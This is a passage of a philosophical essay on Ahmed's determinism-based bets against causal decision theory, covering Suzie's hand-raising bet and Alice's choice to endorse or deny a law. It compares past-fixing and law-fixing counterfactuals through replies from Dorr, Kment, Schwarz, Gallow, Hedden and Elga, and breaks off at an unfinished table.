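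The words "of the actual world" make P refer to *our* laws, even when we ask whether P is true in another possible world. Suppose P had said only "the laws", meaning those of whichever world we are considering, and suppose Suzie in fact lowers her hand. On Lewis's account, the closest world in which she raises it has the same distant past as ours, but a small miracle has given it slightly different laws. Those laws and that past can't determine that she lowers her hand, because she raises it in that world. P with the shorter wording would therefore be false there, and she would have lost $1 by raising her hand.

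Because P refers to our laws, it is still true in that world. That world was in the same state as ours on Christmas Day in 10 million BC, and our laws, applied to that state, still lead to a lowered hand. So whether P is true in a world depends only on what that world was like on that day. This makes P a proposition about the distant past, which Suzie can't influence.

Ahmed's argument against causal decision theory has three premises, each of which has critics: (1) if the theory is true, it gives Suzie correct advice; (2) the theory advises her to raise her hand; and (3) the correct advice is to lower it.

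### Why causal decision theory says to raise the hand

Let p be Suzie's credence in P. On Lewis's account the distant past would be the same whichever she did, so her credence that P would be true is p for both acts. Gibbard and Harper's formula then gives

U(A1) = 10p − 1 × (1 − p) = 11p − 1

U(A2) = 1 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 11p − 10

Raising is worth 9 more than lowering, whatever p is.

| Credence in P | Value of raising | Value of lowering |
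|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −8.9 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 0.9 | 8.9 | −0.1 |

Since Suzie is certain of determinism, p is also her credence that she will lower her hand. The surer she is that she will lower it, the more she thinks she would gain by raising it. As she makes up her mind to raise it, p falls towards 0 and the value of raising falls towards −1, but the value of lowering falls towards −10. The theory would not recommend lowering it at any point in her deliberation.

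Ahmed used Gibbard and Harper's version because it is simple, but he thinks the other main versions give the same verdict. In each column of the betting table, raising her hand is $9 better for Suzie than lowering it, and she has no influence over which column she is in. Raising is therefore the right choice under any theory that includes causal dominance. This verdict depends on holding the past fixed. Kment notes that a causal theory gets the case right if it holds the laws fixed and lets the past vary. P would then be false if she raised her hand and true if she lowered it, so raising would be worth −1 and lowering 1.

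### A certain loss and a certain gain

Suppose Suzie raises her hand. Then the past and the laws determined that she would raise it, so P is false and she loses $1. If she lowers it, they determined that she would lower it, so P is true and she gains $1. This holds for anyone in her position, and she can work it out before she chooses. Her credence in P is 0 given that she raises her hand and 1 given that she lowers it, so the evidential values are

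EV(A1) = 0 × 10 − 1 × 1 = −1

EV(A2) = 1 × 1 − 0 × 10 = 1

Under evidential decision theory, she should lower her hand. Ahmed adds that a bookmaker who kept offering the bet could take any amount of money from someone who kept raising her hand. Kment calls raising the hand self-undermining because it is like betting that you are not taking that very bet.

Nobody ever wins or loses $10, because no history that obeys our laws contains either of those results.

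| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | $10, but only if a law fails | −$1, lawful |
| Lower | $1, lawful | −$10, but only if a law fails |

If P is true, the past and our laws entail that she lowers her hand. If P is false, they entail that she raises it. In either case, she could do otherwise only if something broke one of those laws, so the two cells in which she does otherwise are physically impossible, though neither involves a contradiction.

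The whole case for raising comes from the two unlawful cells. The lawful cells contribute −(1 − p) to the value of raising and p to the value of lowering, which puts lowering ahead by 1. The unlawful cells contribute 10p to raising and −10(1 − p) to lowering, which puts raising ahead by 10. Overall, raising is ahead by 9, which is the difference in the causal calculation.

### Raising the hand as a bet against the laws

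Ahmed also makes the advice look bad in another way. Let N be the proposition that the actual laws have always held and will hold for the next five minutes. If Suzie in fact raises her hand, the closest world in which she raises it is the actual one, where N is true and P is false. If she in fact lowers it, P is true, and the closest world in which she raises it contains a miracle, so N is false there. So in every world relevant to the causal value of raising, she wins $10 if a law has failed and loses $1 if none has. The same reasoning applies to lowering, and Ahmed redraws the table accordingly.

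| | N: the laws hold | A law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Raise | loses $1 | wins $10 |
| Lower | wins $1 | loses $10 |

In the new table, raising is a $1 bet, at odds of 10 to 1, that some law of nature will have failed within five minutes. Suzie is certain that none will have. Ahmed thinks it is obviously irrational for her to bet against a certainty when she could have bet on it.

I think this is less decisive than it looks.

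The new table gives the payoffs correctly, but a causal decision theorist can deny that it shows a foolish bet. Suzie's credence that a law *will* fail is 0, whereas the causal calculation uses her credence that a law *would have* failed if she had raised her hand, which is p. Dominance reasoning also needs columns that are independent of her act in a way the new ones are not, since "a law fails" gets weight p in the upper row and 1 − p in the lower one.

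One can redraw Newcomb's problem in the same way if the predictor is infallible. Taking both boxes then pays $1,001,000 if the predictor has made a mistake and $1,000 otherwise, while taking one box pays nothing if the predictor has made a mistake and $1,000,000 otherwise. Two-boxing looks like a bet that the predictor has made a mistake, even though the agent is certain that it hasn't. Someone who would still take both boxes already accepts an act that one can describe as a bet against a certainty, so a second example may not change her mind.

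### Whether the table lists outcomes that are not open to her

Some causal decision theorists agree that Suzie should lower her hand and deny that their theory says otherwise. They object that the betting table is misleading because Suzie knows that the outcomes in the $10 cells will never happen. They say the table should have only one column, headed "determinism", with a loss of $1 for raising and a gain of $1 for lowering. Causal decision theory would then recommend lowering.

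Ahmed replies that causal decision theorists cannot draw that table. Before she decides, Suzie gives some credence to the possibility that she will lower her hand and P is true. In that case, P would still have been true if she had raised her hand. So she must give the same credence to "if I raised my hand, P would be true". The formula uses this credence, p, as the weight on winning $10, and p is zero only if she is already certain that she won't lower her hand. A parallel argument applies to losing $10. A causal decision theorist who leaves out these cells is therefore no longer using the formula.

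This is a good answer to anyone who defends the theory as Gibbard and Harper or Lewis stated it, but it doesn't show that every causal theory must count the two cells. Sandgren and Williamson reply that a causal theorist can first use what she knows about the actual world to decide which outcomes to consider, and then calculate with counterfactuals. They delete the two cells on that basis, but they present the result as a new decision theory and so concede Ahmed's point about the old one.

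### Whether her act influences the past

Another reply is to keep the formula and deny that P is outside Suzie's influence. Peter Menzies and Huw Price defended an agency theory of causation in 1993, on which causes are essentially things we can use to control other things. One event depends causally on another if the correlation between them would survive even if a free agent could directly manipulate the second. Ahmed illustrates this with quantum experiments in which an experimenter's choice of detector setting is correlated with the earlier state of the particles. On the agency theory, the later choice influences the earlier state.

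The correlation between Suzie's act and P also holds however freely she acts, so on this theory she influences whether P is true. Her credence that P would be true is 0 if she raises her hand and 1 if she lowers it, and under causal decision theory she should lower it.

Ahmed doubts that a theory with this result is still about causation. Our everyday concept of causation helps us find out what we can manipulate, which is the only use the agency theory considers, but it probably also helps us follow continuous processes, make predictions and give explanations. He could accept backwards causation in a few strange quantum experiments. But saving causal decision theory here would require every act in a deterministic world to be a cause of all the past events that determined it. He admits that he has no further argument against someone who accepts this. Such a person can take his case to show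 that if causal decision theory is true, everything we do influences the distant past.

In *"Click!" Bait for Causalists*, Price and Liu (2018) turn the agency view into a dilemma for causal decision theory. They begin with an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A man notices that whenever he says "Click!" before opening an envelope, it doesn't contain a bill, and he can find no ordinary explanation. Dummett thought it would be rational for him to keep saying it. Price and Liu add a charge of tuppence for each "Click!", which makes this a Newcomb problem. The bill is either in the envelope or not, and he would save tuppence by keeping quiet, but people who pay to say the word never get bills.

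A causal decision theorist might deny that saying "Click!" causes the envelope to contain no bill, on the ground that causes never come after their effects. Price and Liu then ask why a rule about the order of events should settle what it is rational to do. Alternatively, she might say that causal relations are whatever relations a rational agent would rely on to get what they want. Then she has to know what is rational before she can say what causes what, so her theory can't guide her in a disputed case.

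Price and Liu don't count every correlation as a means of control. In the smoking gene case, people who quit smoking to avoid cancer get it just as often as those who keep smoking, so quitting doesn't help. By contrast, people in Suzie's position who lower their hands to gain $1 always gain it, so by Price and Liu's standard she has as much reason as Dummett's man to say that she brings about the past state she wants. But the same standard favours taking one box in Newcomb's problem, since people who do so get rich. Causal decision theory would then survive in name, but it would no longer recommend taking both boxes, the verdict that led most of its supporters to adopt it.

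### Whether the case is just Newcomb's problem again

Each number in Suzie's table is −10, plus 11 if P is true, plus 9 if she raises her hand. Newcomb's problem has the same form, with $1,000,000 for a past prediction of one-boxing and $1,000 for taking the second box. In both cases the larger prize depends on a past fact correlated with the act of the agent, who can always collect the smaller prize.

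In a passage that McNamara quotes, Elga concludes that the causal dominance argument applies to Suzie just as it does to the two-boxer, and that anyone who likes causal decision theory is under some pressure to endorse raising. McNamara disagrees and thinks the cases differ in important ways. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends causal decision theory partly by emphasising that deterministic laws act as predictors.

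Ahmed gives two reasons why his case adds something to Newcomb's problem. First, everyone he had asked about Suzie, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, wanted her to lower her hand, including the causal decision theorists, whereas many thoughtful people would take both boxes even if the predictor were infallible. Second, an infallible predictor is easy to dismiss as fantasy, but plenty of sensible people believe that determinism is true and that they still make free choices, and a decision theory ought to give them good advice.

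The second point is fair. The first depends on what people have in mind when they judge the case, and Schwarz argues in the blog post *Fixing the Past and the Laws* that the usual presentation misleads them. His example is the sentence "everything is just as it actually is", which can be read in two ways. On the first reading it can't be false, so someone who bets on it is sure to win. On the second it specifies our world in every detail, and would have been false if anything had been different. When we ask what would have happened if she had bet against it, we naturally switch to the second reading and find that she would have won that bet too.

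Schwarz thinks something similar happens with P. When people hear that "the actual laws" and the past determine that Suzie lowers her hand, they take this to be true if she lowers it and false if she doesn't. On that reading, she controls whether P is true, and causal decision theory also recommends lowering her hand if she is betting on it. The calculation that favours raising her hand depends on reading P as purely about the distant past. Schwarz would prefer to name a particular system of laws and spell P out as a list of possible past states.

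He also asks how Billy would know whom to pay. Billy can't inspect the world of 10 million BC, so he would presumably watch Suzie's hand and infer whether P was true. But then her winnings depend on her hand and not on the past, so under causal decision theory she should again lower it. Ahmed saw this difficulty and suggested a version without a bookmaker, in which the agent cares whether P is true. As Schwarz describes it, she strongly wants P to be true and also likes raising her hand.

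Schwarz has no strong intuition about that version, but he leans towards raising. P is in effect a prediction that she will lower her hand. It would be good news if the past contained that prediction, but she can't affect whether it does, and she can still do what she enjoys. His reaction doesn't refute Ahmed, but it shows that agreement about the bet with Billy may not carry over to the version that tests causal decision theory most cleanly.

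In a simpler bet from McNamara, causal decision theory's advice is harder to defend by comparison with Newcomb's problem. You may accept or decline a bet that pays $1 if P is true and costs $1 if it is false, where P now says that the past and the laws determine that you accept. If you accept, you are certain to gain $1, and if you decline, you get nothing. With the past fixed, the causal value of accepting is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is your credence that you will accept. If you are only 30% confident that you will, accepting is worth −0.4, so under the theory you should turn down a certain dollar just because you expect to decline. A two-boxer can't defend this advice by appeal to dominance, because accepting is better if P is true and declining is better if P is false.

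### The same bet with chancy laws

A causal decision theorist could also reject the first premise by saying either that the past doesn't determine Suzie's act or that she isn't making a real decision. Ahmed answers with a version that has smaller payoffs and doesn't assume determinism. The laws are chancy, and they make Q, a proposition about the distant past, a good but imperfect sign of what she will do. Her credence in Q is 20% given that she raises her hand and 80% given that she lowers it.

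| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| A1: raise the hand | wins $3 | loses $1 |
| A2: lower the hand | wins $1 | loses $3 |

For example, the laws might give her an 80% chance of lowering her hand if Q is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If her initial credence in Q is 0.5, her credence is 0.4 in each combination where her act fits the past (lowering with Q, raising without it) and 0.1 in each of the other two. The laws allow all four combinations, and some people who raise their hands win $3.

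Let q be her credence in Q. The causal values are

U(A1) = 3q − (1 − q) = 4q − 1

U(A2) = q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

Raising is ahead by 2, whatever q is. The evidential values are

EV(A1) = 0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2

EV(A2) = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2

Lowering is ahead by 0.4. The two theories disagree just as they did before, although every outcome is now physically possible.

Ahmed generalises the example. Let the payoffs be x, −1, 1 and −x, and let n be both her credence in Q given that she raises her hand and her credence that Q is false given that she lowers it. Causal decision theory recommends raising whenever x is more than 1, and evidential decision theory recommends lowering whenever x is less than (1 − n)/n. If n is less than one half, some x meets both conditions. Even when n is 0.49, so that her act is very weak evidence about the past, the theories conflict if x is 1.02.

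Ahmed uses this to answer the causal decision theorist who says her theory doesn't apply to deterministic cases. She would have to say the same about cases with chancy laws of this kind, and any evidence that our world has either sort of law would be evidence that her theory doesn't apply to us. Ahmed thinks a decision theory should apply to the choices people actually face, whether or not those choices are free in some more demanding sense.

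But the example also makes it harder to blame the original verdict on physical impossibility. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree here because the act is evidence about a past that it doesn't influence, which can happen even when every cell is possible. Determinism is the extreme case, where n is 0 and the evidence is conclusive.

It is less clear that causal decision theory gives *bad* advice in the chancy version. Ahmed says that it is irrational for Suzie to raise her hand because doing so amounts to a bet at 3 to 1 on Q, to which the laws require her to give only 20% credence. But that 20% is her credence in Q given that she raises her hand, and a causal decision theorist denies that this is the right credence to use. The causal decision theorist will say that this is Newcomb's problem with an 80% reliable predictor, and that Suzie should take the extra $2. Ahmed can no longer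 reply that everyone who raises her hand is certain to lose.

His own diagnosis also fits the deterministic version better. He compares causal decision theory to someone who has learned from an oracle that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal but none of those on clay, and who then bets on Federer in their next match on clay. The mistake is to rely on the record for all matches when the record for clay matches is known and more specific. Causal decision theory similarly judges Suzie's acts by their results across a range of nearby worlds, even though she already knows how each act will turn out if she in fact performs it. In the chancy version she doesn't know this, because raising might win $3 or lose $1, and the dispute is over how to weigh those two outcomes.

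Kment holds that causal decision theory goes wrong when facts that an agent can't influence might rule out one of her acts, and that she should follow it when she is certain that they rule out none. By that standard, Suzie should lower her hand in the deterministic case and raise it in the chancy one. Sandgren and Williamson, who also attribute the theory's failure to violations of the laws of nature, leave cases with thoroughly chancy laws for future work.

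Kment's line allows him to reject the causal verdict in Ahmed's original case and still take both boxes in many versions of Newcomb's problem, but it makes his advice change suddenly. Suppose the payoffs are the original $10 and $1, and the laws are chancy with n equal to 0.001. People who raise their hands then lose about 99 cents on average, and people who lower them gain about 99 cents, almost exactly as under determinism. On Kment's theory, Suzie should raise her hand in this case but lower it if the laws are deterministic and n is 0. Sandgren and Williamson point out that a tiny change in probability can mark a real difference, since a lawful win of $10 has gone from impossible to very unlikely. Ahmed needs no such line, because on the evidential view Suzie should lower her hand in both cases.

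## Bets on the laws of nature and on history

A person who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem can defend raising the hand in Suzie's bet on the same grounds. That defence is harder to make in another of Ahmed's cases, where causal decision theory seems to tell an honest scientist that she may deny a theory she believes. Schwarz has no firm view about Suzie's bet, but in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* he calls the scientist's case the real challenge.

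### A scientist who only wants to tell the truth

Alice, as Dorr calls her, is about to publish a paper on whether a certain deterministic system of laws, L, governs the universe. Her experiments support L, and she is 99% confident that it is true. She still has to write the conclusion, which must either endorse or deny L, and she cares only about saying something true. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren 2021) gives the payoffs as follows.

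| | L is true | L is false |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | 1 | 0 |
| Deny L | 0 | 1 |

Alice doesn't know what L implies about her own choice, so her choice gives her no evidence about whether L is true. Her credence in L is 0.99 whichever act she considers. The evidential value of endorsing L is therefore 0.99, and that of denying it is 0.01. Nearly everyone agrees that she should endorse it.

On Gibbard and Harper's formula, the value of each act is her credence that she would speak truly if she did it. Ahmed's argument is that, given Lewis's small miracles, "I would speak truly if I endorsed L" entails "I would speak truly if I denied L". Nobody can rationally be more confident of a claim than of something it entails, so denying L must score at least as well as endorsing it. Kment proves the entailment in a few steps:

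1. Suppose that Alice would speak truly if she endorsed L. Then L is true in the closest worlds in which she endorses it.
2. Those worlds have the same past as ours until shortly before she acts. So do the closest worlds in which she denies L.
3. L is deterministic, so a world in which she endorses L and a world in which she denies it cannot both obey L if they have the same past.
4. So L is false in the closest worlds in which she denies it, and she would speak truly if she denied it.

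The entailment doesn't run the other way, because L may be false whatever she does.

| What is actually the case | If she endorsed L | If she denied L |
|---|---|---|
| L is true and she endorses it | She would be right | She would be right, since a miracle would have made L false |
| L is true and she denies it | She would be wrong, since a miracle would have made L false | She would be wrong |
| L is false | She would be wrong | She would be right |

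The last row leaves out a few odd worlds in which L is false but would have been true if she had acted differently. Let e be her credence that she will endorse L. Then

U(endorse) = 0.99e

U(deny) = 0.99e + 0.01

At e = 0.5, denying L has a value of 0.505 and the other act has a value of 0.495. Whatever e is, denying L is ahead by 0.01, which is her credence that L would be false either way. Dorr notes that the theory *requires* her to deny L as long as that credence is above zero. If she were certain of L, the two acts would tie, so the theory would permit her to deny L even if she cared only about the truth, a result that Kment calls absurd.

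Frank, the philosopher who staked his career on a law, had reason to do whatever he already expected to do. Alice cannot avoid the problem that way. Suppose she follows the reasoning and becomes sure that she will deny L. She is disappointed, because she expects to say something false, but she still prefers to deny L. Her credence that she would speak truly by endorsing L has fallen to 0, while her credence that she would speak truly by denying it is still 0.01.

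In *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz imagines how the agent might explain herself to a colleague who has endorsed L. She would have to say that she believes L, but that L would have been false if she had endorsed it, so she would have said something false either way. She could add that he should be grateful she didn't endorse L, because if she had, his endorsement would have been false too.

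### The same verdict without counterfactuals

In the later post, Schwarz reaches the verdict with an ordinary decision table whose columns concern only the distant past, so the verdict does not depend on Lewis's account of counterfactuals.

| | The past and L entail that she endorses L | The past and L entail that she denies L |
|---|---|---|
| Endorse L | Very probably right | Certainly wrong |
| Deny L | Certainly right | Very probably wrong |

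If the past and L entail that she endorses L, but she denies it, then L is false and her denial is correct. If they entail that she denies L, but she endorses it, then L is false and her endorsement is wrong. Denial is therefore slightly better in each case, and she cannot influence which case she is in.

This table shows a similarity to Newcomb's problem that the first table did not. Alice's choice is no evidence about L, but it is very strong evidence about the distant past. If she endorses L, she is almost certainly in the left-hand column, where she does well. A determined two-boxer could say that being in that column is like finding the million in the box, and that denying L adds a small bonus. But the bonus is strange, because it replaces a very probable success with a certain one, and the certainty comes from supposing that L has failed, when she is 99% sure that it has not.

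Ahmed reaches the same conclusion from a general principle. It permits an act if every world in which the agent does it is at least as good for her as any world in which she does the alternative, provided the two worlds agree on all the *particular* facts that her choice doesn't influence. Denying L passes this test. If Alice endorses L in some world and is right, then L holds there, so it fails in any world with the same past in which she denies it, and she is right in that world too. Ahmed thinks that a theory must include this principle to count as causal.

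The argument depends on the word "particular". Ahmed counts the state of the universe long ago as a particular fact but does not count laws as particular facts, so the worlds he compares must share a past but may differ in their laws. Dorr doubts that this is the only or best way to spell out the idea that agents should hold fixed what they cannot influence. Taken literally, that idea applies to the laws as much as to the past. Under determinism, an agent comparing different acts can't hold both fixed, and Ahmed's principle holds the past fixed instead of the laws.

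### Dorr's defence of a causal theory that keeps the laws

Suppose instead that we hold the laws fixed and let the microscopic past vary. If L is true, it would have been true whichever conclusion Alice wrote. Endorsing L is then worth 0.99 to her and denying it 0.01, as on the evidential theory. The same change gives Ahmed's preferred answer about Suzie, that she should lower her hand. Dorr therefore treats Ahmed's cases as evidence about counterfactuals, and he thinks they support keeping Gibbard and Harper's formula unchanged and rejecting the small miracles.

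Ahmed had considered a package of this kind and called it unmotivated and arbitrary. He thinks causal decision theory is attractive because of the idea that you should do what you expect to *cause* the best results, and ignore whatever else your act might reveal. Dorr's theory departs from that idea, because it gives Suzie credit for a past that she would not have caused. Ahmed argues that if we give up that idea, we may as well be evidential decision theorists.

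Dorr answers that his theory has two sources of support that do not depend on a slogan about causes. One is our judgement about particular cases, chiefly Newcomb's problem and medical cases like that of the smoking gene. The other is the explanation people naturally give for taking both boxes, which is that they would get a thousand dollars more if they took both than if they took one. This explanation is a counterfactual that does not mention causation. Philosophers have never managed to say exactly how causes and counterfactuals are related, though we may be tempted to bring in causes when someone challenges the explanation. Dorr thinks it is a stable position to rely on the counterfactuals while admitting that things occasionally depend counterfactually on an act without being caused by it.

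Dorr does concede to Ahmed that it would be odd if the counterfactuals that matter for decisions differed from everyday ones, since decisions are so important to us that our language ought to have a conditional suited to them. His theory avoids that oddity only if everyday counterfactuals also hold the laws of nature fixed, so his defence of the decision theory depends on his account of ordinary speech.

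Schwarz prefers Dorr's theory to the evidential one, but with reservations. In the version of Suzie's case without a bookmaker, the agent wants P to be true but likes raising her hand. Dorr's theory tells her to lower it, because the past would then have been as she wants. But her lowering it would not be the reason the past was that way. The act has no good results and she doesn't enjoy it, so Schwarz asks what is supposed to be good about it. Causal decision theorists have always asked one-boxers much the same question, so Dorr needs an answer that one-boxers could not also give. His best answer is probably that the counterfactuals differ: the million would not have been in the box if the two-boxer had left the second box behind, whereas the past would have been different if the agent had lowered her hand. Schwarz doubts that this difference should matter to someone who cares about results.

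### Betting on History

Williamson and Sandgren think Dorr's theory has a worse problem, because Alice's predicament recurs when the paper is about the past. In *Betting on History*, a scientist is about to publish on H, the claim that the universe was once in a certain exact state. She is 99% confident of H and certain of determinism, and she wants only to endorse the truth.

If we hold the laws fixed, the proof above also works with H in place of L. Suppose she would be right if she endorsed H. In the closest worlds where she endorses it, H is true and our laws hold, so H and our laws together lead to her endorsing it. If she had denied H, our laws would still have held, so H would have been false and her denial correct. The values of endorsing and denying H are again 0.99e and 0.99e + 0.01, so she should deny a claim she is almost certain is true.

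The case works only if H is extremely precise. A claim that the early universe was hot and dense, or that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, would still have been true if she had written a different conclusion, because on Dorr's theory the past would have differed only microscopically. His theory therefore doesn't mislead historians and cosmologists, whereas the version with small miracles misleads anyone who makes a sincere claim about a deterministic law. Dorr can also say that nobody could grasp a proposition as complicated as H, let alone collect evidence for it.

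Williamson and Sandgren reply that causal decision theorists can't dismiss the case as far-fetched, because their own theory was developed in response to a far-fetched case. The bet is coherent, and a correct theory never recommends something irrational. Someone who had lost money on H would take no comfort in the fact that her theory of counterfactuals fits ordinary English. The complexity of H may not matter much either. A person can bet on H without understanding it, just as she can bet that a sealed file is accurate without reading it. In Schwarz's early version of the case, God has told the bettor that the claim about the past is true.

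Dorr also suggests that what stays fixed could vary from world to world. In a world with simple laws and a complicated beginning, the laws would have been the same if people had acted differently. In a world with a simple beginning and hugely complicated laws, the beginning would have been the same instead. The problem remains, though, because the scientist in *Betting on History* may live in a world like ours, with simple laws, and under this rule those laws would still stay fixed.

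### Kment's bet and a bet on both at once

Kment's own counterexample to the law-keeping version is a modified form of Suzie's bet, and it needs no scientist with strange evidence. Suzie's proposition P was about what *our* laws imply, given the state of the world in the distant past. Kment replaces it with P2, which is true in a possible world if that world's laws, applied to the state *our* world was in at noon yesterday, lead to Suzie lowering her hand. The payoffs are unchanged.

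If the laws would have been the same whatever Suzie did, P2 would also have had the same truth value, because the state it mentions is always our world's. The calculation from her first bet then applies with P2 in place of P. Under Dorr's theory, she should raise her hand and lose a dollar, when she could have gained one by lowering it. Ahmed made the same objection to the version with small miracles, but here it doesn't depend on the scientist's impossibly detailed evidence, because Suzie needs no opinion about what yesterday's state was.

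So a decision theory seems open to exploitation by a bet on whichever it holds fixed, the laws or the past. Schwarz's 2014 post describes a different difficulty, raised by a bet on both together. Let P be the claim that the early universe was in a state from which L leads to the agent lowering her arm. Lowering her arm signals that she accepts the conjunction of L and P, and raising it signals that she rejects it. She has strong evidence for both claims, so it seems that she should lower her arm. But L and P together entail that she lowers it, so if she raises it, the conjunction is false and her signal is certainly true. If she lowers it, her signal might be false. This holds on any consistent way of supposing that she raises her arm, so evidential decision theory also tells her to reject a conjunction that she has excellent reason to believe.

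The evidential theorist can reasonably reply that anyone who raises her arm here does signal the truth, and can know that before she moves. She is like someone who is almost sure that she will stay silent all evening, but who can make "I won't stay silent" true by saying it. Williamson and Sandgren take a similar view of a variant of Alice's case in which a physicist has discovered that L determines that she won't endorse it. They think she should then deny L, although her confidence in L hasn't changed. Endorsing L is sensible in the original case partly because she has no idea what L implies about her.

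### Causes in place of counterfactuals

If causal decision theory runs into problems whichever counterfactuals it uses, perhaps it should not use them. Alice is confident that L is true, so surely she should think that endorsing L would be an effective way to bring it about that she speaks the truth, whatever the closest miraculous worlds are like. One could then advise her, without using counterfactuals, to choose the act whose *effects* she expects to be best.

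Kment gives a case against this. You and Mary each have a button on your desk. If either of you presses your button today, the Department of World Improvement will make the world better tomorrow morning. It responds to the first press and then disconnects both buttons. Your button will disappear at 8 p.m., and you are certain that Mary will press hers shortly afterwards, whatever you do. You want the world to improve and don't care who or what brings it about.

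If you press, your press causes the improvement and pre-empts Mary's press, which would otherwise have caused it. If you don't press, nothing you do causes the improvement. On a theory that ranks acts by their effects, you must therefore press. But the world will improve anyway, so pressing gains you nothing. Gibbard and Harper's formula gives the right result, because your credence that the world would improve is 1 for both acts.

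Brian Hedden used a similar case in 2023 to argue that agents should follow counterfactuals rather than causation. In the version that Gallow reports, you want a window broken, and someone has already thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window itself. Throwing takes some effort, so it would *cause* what you want but leave you slightly worse off.

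Gallow agrees that you shouldn't throw and denies that causal decision theory implies otherwise. He distinguishes two relations that "cause" can stand for. One holds between particular events, such as your throw and the breaking of the window, and matters for blame. If you throw, you owe the owner a new window. The other is *influence*, which holds when whether one thing happens makes a difference to whether another does. Whether you throw makes no difference to whether the window breaks, so you don't control the breaking. Gallow argues that the founders of causal decision theory meant influence, though they sometimes phrased it carelessly.

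Hedden also thinks that a causal theory would ignore the value of acts an agent enjoys for their own sake, since a walk doesn't cause itself. Gallow answers that outcomes in Lewis's formula include the act, and works through an example in which a pleasant walk before dinner scores 3 and sitting at home scores 1.

These replies protect causal decision theory from the button and rock cases, but only by making it rely on something very close to counterfactuals, which brings back the problem in Alice's case. Kment sees a dilemma. If "what you influence" means what would be different if you acted differently, the theory goes wrong on Ahmed's bets, and if it means what your act causes, the theory goes wrong in the button case. There may be a way to avoid both problems. Williamson and Sandgren point out that theorists who treat causal dependence as basic could stipulate that L does not depend on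 Alice's choice. The theory would then give Alice the right advice. But P would also be independent of Suzie's choice, and Williamson and Sandgren admit that the theory would then recommend raising her hand.

### Hedden's bet

Hedden's third case is another form of Suzie's bet. His proposition, Q, is that the initial state and the laws, *whatever they are*, entail that she lowers her hand. He thinks a causal theory must recommend raising it, because the initial state and the laws are outside her control and raising is better whether Q is true or false. He says a counterfactual theory recommends lowering it, whether or not the theory allows miracles.

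Gallow disputes both claims. He argues that raising her hand while Q is true is contradictory, not just unlawful, so it has no value for the dominance argument to compare. He also argues that her having no control over the initial state and none over the laws doesn't imply that she has no control over the two together. In his example, two photons each have a 50% chance of passing through a filter whatever the agent does, but she can change the chance that both pass. It is 41% if she prepares them so that they tend to behave alike, and 9% if she prepares them so that they tend to behave differently.

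As for the counterfactual theory, the dispute turns on what the laws would be in a world that contains a small miracle. Suppose Suzie in fact raises her hand, and consider the miraculous world in which she lowers it. Hedden thinks that its laws would be ours with an added clause stating exactly what happens where the miracle occurs. Those laws would still be deterministic, Q would be true, and she would have won $1. Gallow replies that on Lewis's view only regularities are laws, and a clause about one place and time is not a regularity. The laws of that world would then leave her act open, Q would be false, and she would have lost $10. With q as her credence that she will lower her hand, Gallow's values are

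U(raise) = −1

U(lower) = 11q − 10

Lowering is better only if q is above 9/11 (about 82%). If Suzie starts out expecting to raise her hand, then under the theory she should raise it and lose a dollar.

Gallow's reading seems more faithful to Lewis. The same calculations apply to Kment's bet if we use small miracles, because the world where the miracle occurs then has the same past as ours. The three bets differ by only a word or two, but the advice changes from one to the next.

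| What Suzie's bet is about | Past held fixed (small miracles) | Laws held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| What our laws imply, given the past of the world in question | Raise | Lower |
| What the laws of the world in question imply, given our past | Depends on what she expects to do | Raise |
| What the laws of the world in question imply, given its own past | Depends on what she expects to do | Lower |

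In all three cases, everyone who lowers her hand gains a dollar, so an evidential decision theorist lowers hers each time. Hedden's general thesis is that agents should be guided by what would happen. This doesn't settle what Alice should do, because he takes no side on whether the past or the laws would have been different. Combined with small miracles, the thesis allows her to deny L.

### Accepting that Alice should deny L

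A few philosophers are willing to accept that. According to Schwarz, James Joyce's 2016 review of Ahmed's book first questions whether such cases are proper decisions, but then defends the verdict that the agent should deny the law. *Decision and Dependence*, a doctoral thesis, defends causal decision theory against recent objections generally and disputes the need for new versions of it.

The verdict is easier to accept if Alice has some influence over the laws. On a *Humean* view, named after David Hume, laws are patterns in everything that happens, rather than something that governs events. For Lewis, they are the regularities in the summary that best combines simplicity with information, and that summary has to cover people's acts. *The Tension in Humeanism* concludes that, from a decision-maker's point of view, the laws depend partly on what she decides. If so, Alice might regard denying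 L as helping to make it false.

This goes further than Lewis, who denied that Alice's act would itself break a law or cause the breach. Gallow thinks it is hard to accept that a law would have been broken while denying that she influences whether L is true. The counterfactuals that matter for decisions hold fixed whatever the agent doesn't influence, so if he came to believe that L would have been false had Alice chosen differently, he would conclude that she influences whether L is true. He doesn't believe that counterfactual, and he also rejects the one about the past.

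Even if Alice does influence the laws, the advice remains hard to follow. Her credence in L is 0.99 given that she denies it, and the same given that she endorses it. After writing her denial, she will still be 99% confident that L is true, so she will think that she has told her readers the opposite of the truth, not that she has made L false.

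## A proof that no rule of supposition can meet both causal demands

Allowing small miracles leads Alice to deny a law she believes, and keeping the laws fixed means giving up the dominance argument for raising the hand in Suzie's bet. A causal decision theorist who dislikes all these options may still hope that someone will find a better way to suppose an act. Elga compares the earlier arguments to whack-a-mole because they target one theory at a time. He gives a short proof that covers a whole class of theories, including ones that nobody has formulated.

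The proof assumes only that a theory evaluates every act with a single supposition rule, and that the credences this rule yields obey the laws of probability. Evidential decision theory satisfies both assumptions, as do the causal theories of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and Joyce.

### The two demands

Elga describes two cases in which an agent can either raise her hand or keep it down. Her credences are the same in both cases, but she wants different things. D is the proposition that certain deterministic regularities, such as those of Newtonian mechanics, are exceptionless laws of nature. Her credence in D is above one half, and she is certain that her choice influences neither D nor the distant past.

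In "Betting on the laws", a version of Alice's case, she raises her hand to endorse D or keeps it down to deny D. Being right is worth 1 to her and being wrong 0. The first demand, *Bet*, is that such situations are possible and she should endorse D. The word "exceptionless" rules out the reply that D could remain a law in a world where something violates it.

In "Newcomb on the past", she cares whether H is true, but not whether D is. H is the proposition that the state of the world at the first moment of 1900, together with D, entails that she raises her hand. She values the truth of H at a large amount M and keeping her hand down at a small amount T.

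| | H is true | H is false |
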